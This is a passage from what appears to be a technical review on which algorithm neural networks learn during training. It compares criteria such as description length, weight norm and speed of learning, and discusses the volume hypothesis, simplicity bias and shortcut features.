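The effect of model size differed across these cases. Greater width favoured the Pizza algorithm in modular addition, memorising in regression and the one-layer solution in sorting. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, whether it favoured memorising or generalising depended on the amount of data. Larger language models tended to follow the prompt when it reversed labels, but to rely on what they had learned in training when the prompt contradicted facts.

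Some of the cases fit a weaker pattern, in which greater size helps the algorithm that lacked capacity. A wide embedding lets one attention layer tell close numbers apart, and a wide MLP block makes a long table of tasks easier to store. But to predict a new case from this pattern, researchers would need to know in advance which algorithm lacks capacity and in which part of the network.

Differences in training could also produce some of the apparent effects of size. If every network trains for the same number of steps, those that learn faster will be further along when training stops, which matters when one algorithm later replaces another. A single learning rate may suit one width better than another, but tuning it separately for each width changes both learning rate and width. Families of language models differ in their training text as well as their size. A cleaner sweep would use the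 same data, repeat each width under both scalings, train each network until its algorithm stopped changing, and identify that algorithm by intervening on the network, as Gatmiry and colleagues did.

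## How well do the proposed criteria predict the winner?

Most of the cases had a proposed criterion meant to explain which algorithm training selected, such as a small weight norm or a short description. Researchers can measure some of these quantities only after training ends, which is too late to forecast the outcome.

| Criterion | Computable before training? | Does its value depend on the architecture? | Predicts timing? | Tested by intervention in these cases? | Where it failed |
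|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Yes, for known rivals | No | Yes, with three fitted parameters | Partly, by varying the number of tasks | Recalling a few items; tasks with low kurtosis |
| Weight norm | No | Yes | No | Yes, by ungrokking | Grokking without weight decay |
| Margin | Yes, for some small networks | Yes | No | No | Networks that keep only a few frequencies |
| Degree | Yes | No | Only the order, in kernel models | Partly, by hiding different inputs | AND of 20 bits; some causal transformers |
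| Sensitivity | Yes | No | No | Not directly | Sentiment classification |
| Local learning coefficient | No | Yes | Only roughly | No | Estimates that stopped rising above 32 tasks |
| Speed of learning | Partly, by timing one circuit alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, by slowing one circuit | Late switches to a better fit |

Degree, sensitivity and description length are the easiest to calculate in advance, but they have the same value for every architecture, even though changing the architecture often changed the outcome. Weight norm and the local learning coefficient vary with the architecture, but researchers have to train networks to measure them.

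Of the proposed criteria, speed of learning comes closest to predicting the winner. Nguyen and Reddy used it to predict how the threshold for copying grows with context length, but not the threshold's actual value.

### Random weights and simple functions

Most of these criteria also need a list of rival algorithms. Another line of research avoids needing one by considering every function a network can compute. The parameter-function map matches each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, and some functions take up far more of the weight space than others.

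*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, and so about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r). By that formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, compared with once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ if all functions were equally likely.

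The common functions were simple, in the sense that their lists of 128 outputs compressed well. This fits a general bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) estimates the description length of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions, only that any bias has to follow this pattern.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a bias could matter. Suppose that a function with a K-bit description has probability 2^(−K), and that there are about 2^K such functions. The training set holds 64 of the 128 inputs, the true rule has K = 20, and its rivals have K = 100. A rival fits all 64 labels by luck with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so about 2³⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰ rivals do. Their combined probability is 2³⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁴, while the true rule alone has probability 2⁻²⁰. A random network that fits the training data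 is about 18 trillion times as likely to compute the true rule as one of those rivals. If every function were equally likely, it would instead be about 69 billion times as likely to compute one of the rivals.

All this assumes that training resembles drawing weights at random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea by weakening the bias toward simple functions. They used ten-layer networks of tanh units, which compute complex functions more often when their random weights are larger. After training on half of the 128 inputs, the networks with larger starting weights did much worse on the other half if the true rule was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this bias wasn't strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which doubles with each extra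 bit of description.

Larger starting weights also change the course of training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the random-weight probabilities were responsible. But Mingard and colleagues also combined those probabilities with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the training data, and the result matched the main trends in the functions gradient descent found.

### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

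In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that don't. If so, a network should generalise even without gradient descent. They tested this with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of gradient descent.

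Chiang and colleagues used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. The experiments had to be small because a random labelling would match 32 images only once in about four billion tries. They also rescaled the weights and compared only networks with similar losses. In their slides, they acknowledge that gradient descent would otherwise do much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

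Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between gradient descent and guessing to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs so large that once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss nearly vanishes and gradient descent practically stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent reached 83.6% test accuracy from those weights and 96.3% from standard ones, while guessing reached 82.8%. Changing the scale didn't help guessing, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class these networks predict.

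When gradient descent started from networks found by guessing, it almost always improved their test accuracy, even though they already fitted the training images.

Running gradient descent and guessing on the same networks helps separate the optimiser's influence from the architecture's. Extra width improved gradient descent but left guessing about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to the optimiser. Extra depth made guessing worse and gradient descent either worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

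Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes, far beyond the reach of guessing. Their networks had weights of +1 or −1 only. A method from statistical physics estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. It flips a few weights at a time and becomes less willing to enter combinations that it has already visited often. Once the visits are spread evenly, the size of these penalties shows how common each combination is. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

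| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, across three networks and two datasets. But in a deeper network, for example, it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points when the training set grew from 300 to 600 digits. Pakman and colleagues think the general trend reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with that of another study, which used much larger training sets and mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

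Volume therefore seems to be a better guide when fewer algorithms fit the data. That makes it less useful for predicting which algorithm wins, since the question only arises when more than one fits. These experiments also measured only accuracy, so guessing and gradient descent may reach similar scores with different algorithms.

### When a simpler or larger feature beats a more reliable one

A bias towards simplicity can select the worse rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets whose features need boundaries of different complexity. One cut separates the two classes along the simplest feature, while a harder feature needs four cuts because the classes alternate in five bands. Either feature could classify every example, but the networks relied entirely on the simple one. Shuffling that feature between examples reduced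 performance to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference.

Adding noise then limited the simple feature to at most 95% accuracy, while the harder features could still classify every example correctly. The networks kept using the simple feature. If training trades fit against complexity, as in the formula for in-context regression, the more accurate features should eventually win, but they had not by the end of training.

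These results are also awkward for margin as a criterion. A boundary that used both kinds of feature would have stayed further from the training examples, and the networks didn't find it. (This margin is a distance between inputs and the boundary, whereas the theorem for modular addition concerns the gap between scores at a fixed weight norm.)

Like simplicity, a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) can outweigh its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label). Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated inputs of 100 numbers that contained two features, one that indicated the correct label for 90% of examples and one that did so for 85%. When they made the less reliable feature 64 times larger, ReLU networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, and extra layers strengthened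 the effect. A standard image network similarly relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a smaller square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

Enlarging a feature barely changes the description length of the rule that uses it and doesn't change the rule's degree, so criteria based only on the rule miss the bias toward larger features. Weight norm doesn't seem to explain the bias either. Larger features need smaller weights in linear networks too, yet those networks showed little of the bias.

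*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with a kernel that describes very wide networks in lazy training. The measure rises as a shortcut becomes more closely correlated with the true label, so it isn't independent of predictivity. In a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the measure was high for a shortcut that the network learned early, but it could not detect another that the network learned more slowly.

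Some architectures don't favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by their frequencies, polynomial degree and compressibility. With ReLU units, the functions stayed simple at any depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, they became far more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections and layer normalisation favoured simpler functions, while multiplying internal values, as attention does, favoured more complex ones.

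The difference carried over to trained networks. In one task, the network had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers, modulo M, was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more often. ReLU networks fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other units generalised in all three cases, but only when Teney and colleagues scaled up the values entering those units. Other units failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the target isn't enough. Different units also produced distinctive patterns that none of the team's measures captured.

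### The strongest feature first

Kunin and colleagues predict the order of learning without any measure of simplicity. In alternating gradient flows, their model of two-layer networks with very small starting weights, each dormant unit has a utility:

utility = average over the data of (the unit's output × the remaining error)

The error here is the target minus the network's current output. A dormant unit grows at a rate that depends on its utility. In the two-step process described earlier for modular addition, the first dormant unit to accumulate enough utility becomes active next.

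The network therefore first learns whatever is strongest in the data. In modular addition, strength is the size of each cosine wave in the encoding of the numbers. In one experiment the encoding contained waves of size 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. According to the theory, the minimum wait before the network learns a wave is proportional to 1/size³, so halving the size multiplies the minimum wait by eight if the dormant units are equally large when each wait begins.

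Those waves had frequencies 1, 3 and 5, so a preference for low frequencies would have given the same order. Reversing the strengths would distinguish the two explanations, because the theory then predicts that the highest frequency comes first. If every number has its own input unit, all the waves are equally strong and the theory predicts no order. The order must then depend on the random starting weights, which agrees with the race between frequencies that He and colleagues derived.

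The same reasoning also applies to a simplified transformer that learns regression from examples in its input. It learns one direction at a time, starting with the one along which the inputs vary most.

In these settings the model needs only the data, the architecture and the starting weights, so it can predict both the order and timing of learning before training. But the settings are narrow. Kunin and colleagues have proved that the model converges to gradient descent for only one simple kind of linear network, and they note that real loss curves don't always show clear steps. The order of learning also doesn't settle the final outcome, since the copying circuits appeared first and then faded.

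### Simple in which language?

A description has a length only in a particular language. In a language with AND, OR and NOT, the rule OR takes one operation, while XOR takes four:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

In a language with only AND and XOR, XOR takes one operation and OR takes three:

a XOR b XOR (a AND b)

The simpler rule in one language is the more complex rule in the other.

The choice between general-purpose languages matters less for long programs, because the shortest descriptions in two languages can differ by no more than the fixed length of a translator between them. But many of the rival algorithms in these experiments are short, and a difference of that size can easily change which one counts as simpler. Wurgaft and colleagues ran into this problem with their compressed Python programs. RASP-L is closer to the transformer's own operations, but even there, whether a task has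 a simple program depends on whether the language allows loops.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures and found that they correlated but detected different regularities. The researchers don't consider their own compression method fundamental. Compressing a function's outputs also can't distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, so the Clock and the Pizza would have the same compressed length.

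The random-weight experiments suggest a code based on the network itself. If a network with random weights computes f with probability P(f), an ideal code for that network would give f a length of −log₂ P(f) bits. The most common function of seven input bits would have a length of about 6.5 bits. This length reflects the architecture, but researchers can measure it by counting random draws only for common functions. A function with a length of 40 bits turns up about once in a trillion draws, and one with a length of 100 bits about once in 10³⁰. The length is unknown for most of the algorithms that researchers want to compare.
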